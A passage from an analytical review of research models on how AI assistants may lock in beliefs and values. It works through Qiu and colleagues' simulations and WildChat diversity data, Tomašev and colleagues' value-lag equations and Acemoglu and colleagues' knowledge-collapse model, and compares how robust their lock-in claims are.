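The instructions could explain much of this. They told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, and copying alone reduces variety. If 100 agents each copied a random member of the group in every round, all their beliefs would trace back to a single original after about 200 rounds on average, even with no trust in an authority. The instructions also forbade agents to call an issue complex and required an "unambiguous stance", which favours the ends of the scale. Language-model agents can also drift towards a position built into the model, as the previous section showed. Separating these explanations from feedback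 would require a control group whose authority cannot see the agents' beliefs, and runs at very low trust.

The paper reports an artifact in an earlier version of the simulation. In that version, 100 simulated users consulted a tutor and then added statements to a shared list, which was ranked by importance and limited to the top 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually took over the whole list, research integrity in one and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. When the researchers removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit had been the main cause and abandoned the design.

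### Conversations with ChatGPT

The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract the concepts from each conversation and identify the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. They then arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is 1 if the concepts in a set are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

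They tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether its trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT, which would have learned from more recent human data. Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4. Its trend also turned downward after a GPT-4 update and after one GPT-3.5 update, version 0613. The other results for GPT-3.5, and those for individual heavy users of either model, depend on the measure. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and cells without a value have p below 0.05.

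| Measure of diversity | GPT-3.5 conversations over time | Trend after GPT-3.5 version 0125 | Heavy users after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-related concepts (main measure) | Rose | Turned down | Fell (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage, all concepts | Fell | Turned down | Fell (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage, without automated messages | Rose | Turned down (p = 0.15) | Fell (p = 0.35) |
| Depth in the tree, value-related concepts | Fell | Turned down (p = 0.41) | Fell (p = 0.98) |
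| Spread over topics, value-related concepts | No clear trend (p = 0.09) | Turned up (p = 0.06) | Fell (p = 0.04) |
| Difference between conversations, value-related concepts | Rose | Turned down (p = 0.63) | Fell (p = 0.03) |

All six estimates for heavy users point downward, but only two are statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure is not one of them. Support for both hypotheses grows when the analysis includes conversations that probably came from automated programs, which is a warning sign because a program has no values for an AI to narrow. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why diversity drops after updates. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them.

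The measures also describe what people write about, not what they believe. Two users who ask about abortion mention the same concept even if they hold opposite views, so diversity of concepts could fall while disagreement stays the same.

The three parts of the paper therefore test different claims. The mathematical model concerns a question with a true answer and a steady supply of evidence. The simulated agents argue about contested judgements and receive no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether their beliefs would resist it. WildChat records the range of subjects in conversations. Qiu and colleagues connect the parts by treating loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in, but their model doesn't support this. When $r$ is below 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth and people also become more alike, so a fall in diversity can't be used to tell whether a population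 is learning or locking in an error.

### Values that fall behind

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, introduced earlier, an assistant's estimate $p_i$ follows a person's values $x_i$ at a learning rate $\lambda$, and the person moves back towards the estimate. The full equation for the person's values is:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_i(t) - x_i(t)\bigr) + w\,\bigl(e_i(t) - x_i(t)\bigr) + w_s\bigl(\bar x_i(t) - x_i(t)\bigr) + \text{noise}$$

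The AI pull $\alpha$ was written as $\mu$ in the shorter version given earlier. The conditions $e_i$ are the values that would serve the person best in current circumstances, and $w$ is how strongly people learn from them. $\bar x_i$ is the average of the values held by the person's contacts, and $w_s$ is the contacts' influence. The noise represents random exploration.

If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, everything eventually moves at that speed. The assistant's estimate moves by $\lambda(x-p)$ per step, so it trails the person by $v/\lambda$. Contacts can be left out if everyone faces the same conditions, because their influence then does not change the population's average. The average person moves by $w(e-x) - \alpha(x-p)$ per step. Setting this equal to $v$ gives:

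$$e - x = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

This matches the formula in the paper. With an AI pull of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.05, the bracketed term equals 7, so people trail conditions seven times as far as they would without AI. At the paper's default learning weight of 0.05, they are 140 steps behind instead of 20. But the lag stays finite and stops growing once people and assistants move as fast as conditions do. An assistant that learns quickly adds little to the lag.

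The factor of seven assumes that conditions drift steadily in one direction. In the paper's simulations, conditions take each step in a random direction, so people don't have to keep up with continued change in one direction. The same equations then imply that the AI still causes a delay, but makes the typical distance from conditions only about 2.5 times as large.

The standard simulation had 1,000 people with values in 60 dimensions, 20 of which concerned their own community. Tomašev and colleagues varied the AI pull alone and paired with the assistant's learning rate, people's learning weight, social influence or exploration. With a stronger pull, people's values served them less well in changing conditions. Recovery from sudden shocks also took longer, especially when the pull was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. They never varied more than two inputs at a time, and the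 main simulations all used the same linear rule for changing values.

In the main model, what the paper calls value lock-in is a delay, unlike the false belief in Qiu and colleagues' model, which is permanent. After an extreme shock, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered, while one with a pull of 0.5 seemed trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. At the default settings, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap remained at that point with the strong pull and about 6% with the weak one. The larger gap would have continued to halve about every 89 steps. A theorem in the paper's appendix proves that displacements always die out if all the parameters are positive.

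A delay can still be harmful, and users may not notice it. In the model, they use the assistant less when its estimate differs from their values, but under steady drift that difference is $v/\lambda$ regardless of the pull. At the default drift and a learning rate of 0.05, they would use it 99% of the time, however far their values and its estimate have fallen behind. The model also keeps the pull constant when use declines, so the assistant would still fully influence a person who had nearly stopped using it. This makes little difference under slow drift but could exaggerate the delay after a large shock.

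Whether the delay is bad depends on where conditions are heading. The model assumes that adapting to them is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, attachment to older values could be a safeguard.

Some of the paper's variants have more serious effects:

- If the assistant also filters what people learn about the world, the lag grows. When half of what people learn reflects the assistant's estimate, the lag in the example rises from 140 steps to 300. It has no upper limit as the filtered share approaches 1.
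- If conditions themselves follow people's values, as when institutions respond to public opinion, the AI slows the whole society. With an institutional response of 0.05, conditions change at an eighth of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with half without AI.
- If developers also train every assistant towards one fixed set of values, people's values stay away from conditions permanently. With this training as strong as the assistant's learning from its user, and the default values for everything else, a person without social contacts ends up halfway between the two.

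The last variant also reduces diversity. Two groups whose conditions are at +1 and −1 would settle at +0.5 and −0.5. In the main model, assistants have no lasting effect on diversity if conditions stay the same, because each one eventually learns its user's values and stops shifting them. Social influence causes the collapse of diverse values that the paper warns about. If contacts have as much influence as conditions, the two groups settle at a third of their original positions with or without AI. They remain distinct if people regularly replace their contacts with others whose values resemble their own.

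### Less reason to learn

People can also stop correcting their beliefs even if they don't trust an AI too much. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models people who need both general and specific knowledge to make a decision. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds and shares work in general, as well as their own plans and tolerance for risk. Studying provides both kinds of knowledge, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people. An AI that gives accurate personal recommendations gives people less reason to study. Each person's decision improves at first, but the community produces less general knowledge.

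The precision of general knowledge, $X$, changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + S_t} + d^2$$

where $S_t$ is the precision of new public evidence, which is proportional to people's total effort, and $d^2$ is the variance added because the world changes. When $X$ is steady, the shared estimate moves a fraction $S/(X+S)$ of the way towards new evidence in each period. Rearranging the equation shows that this fraction equals $Xd^2$. With $d^2 = 1$, for instance, reducing $S$ from 2 to 0.5 lowers the fraction from 0.73 to 0.50. Less learning therefore slows down the correction of shared beliefs, even if people interpret all the evidence correctly.

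In some cases, general knowledge disappears entirely. People study less when there is less general knowledge, because it makes studying more worthwhile. Keeping a small stock $X$ of knowledge from shrinking takes effort proportional to $X^2$. If effort $E$ lowers a person's utility by $E^k/k$, people choose effort proportional to $X^{1/(2(k-1))}$. When $k$ is below 1.25, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as $X$ shrinks, so knowledge vanishes once it is low enough. With $k = 1.2$, for example, chosen effort is proportional to $X^{2.5}$. With $k = 1.5$, it is proportional to $X$, and knowledge recovers.

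This line does not depend on the AI, so the trap can exist without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues show that more accurate personal advice widens the range of starting points that lead into the trap, and that beyond a certain accuracy all of them do. Better sharing of general knowledge among people narrows that range.

After a collapse, the shared estimate stops responding to the world and its error grows without limit, but people know it is unreliable because its precision has fallen to zero. In Qiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people are wrong and increasingly certain. The remedies would also differ, because lowering users' trust in the AI would help against false certainty but would not by itself restore knowledge that nobody has produced.

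The collapse depends on the strong assumptions that personal knowledge has no value without general knowledge and that the AI supplies no general knowledge of its own. The paper relaxes the second assumption by letting AI systems generate some new general knowledge. The collapsed state then retains some general knowledge, so $Xd^2$ is above zero and the shared estimate follows the world slowly instead of stagnating completely.

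### Comparing the meanings of lock-in

The models do not share a common core that produces lock-in, so their agreement on the word "lock-in" is not derivational robustness. Qiu and colleagues' result comes from counting evidence repeatedly, Tomašev and colleagues' from an assistant that remembers old values, and Acemoglu and colleagues' from weaker incentives to study. Acemoglu and colleagues' main model lacks even the loop in which an AI learns from its users, because the AI's accuracy is fixed regardless of what people believe.

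The weight that people give to new evidence or conditions can be compared across the models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, it shrinks towards zero once $r$ exceeds 1. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, it stays at $w$, so people eventually catch up. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it is $Xd^2$, which reaches zero only after a complete collapse. Whether AI causes a permanent error or a delay depends largely on whether anything keeps this weight above zero.

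The robustness table adapts the earlier table's format and covers three claims. A permanent false belief, or a permanent gap between values and conditions, persists however much evidence arrives. Delayed adaptation means that people adjust to a change more slowly than they would without AI. Loss of diversity means that AI makes people's beliefs or values more alike, and that this effect lasts. "Untested" means that neither the paper nor the calculations above test the claim.

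| Model | Permanent false belief or gap | Delayed adaptation | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, $r$ above 1 | Holds | Untested, since the truth never changes | Fails, since estimates converge with or without AI |
| The same, total trust capped at 1 | Fails | Untested | Fails, for the same reason |
| The same, $r$ above 1, but everyone allows for change | Fails | Untested | Untested |
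| Their language-model agents | Untested, since there is no true answer | Untested, since no evidence arrives | Beliefs converge, but the cause is untested |
| Tomašev and colleagues, main model | Fails | Holds whenever conditions change | Fails if conditions stay the same |
| The same, with developers' fixed values | Holds | Untested | Holds |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, main model | Holds after a collapse, but without false certainty | Holds if AI reduces effort | Untested |

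Delayed adaptation occurs in both models that test for it, for different reasons. Permanent error requires a further condition, such as unlimited confidence, a fixed target in every assistant, or a complete end to learning. Loss of diversity has the weakest support from the mathematical models. It does not occur in the message-editing model analysed earlier either if people all hear each other equally, because the AI shifts everyone's opinion but leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

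The delay also depends on two parameters that nobody has estimated from data, the AI pull and the assistant's learning rate. Tomašev and colleagues chose values for both in their simulations, and under steady drift their ratio determines how much assistants lengthen the delay. At a ratio of 0.1, assistants would lengthen it by a tenth, and at a ratio of 6 they would multiply it by seven. Developers could measure the learning rate of their own assistants by recording how long one takes to reflect a change in what a user wants. Measuring the pull is harder because it requires comparing two groups of people whose values have recently changed, those who keep using an assistant that remembers their old values and those who don't.
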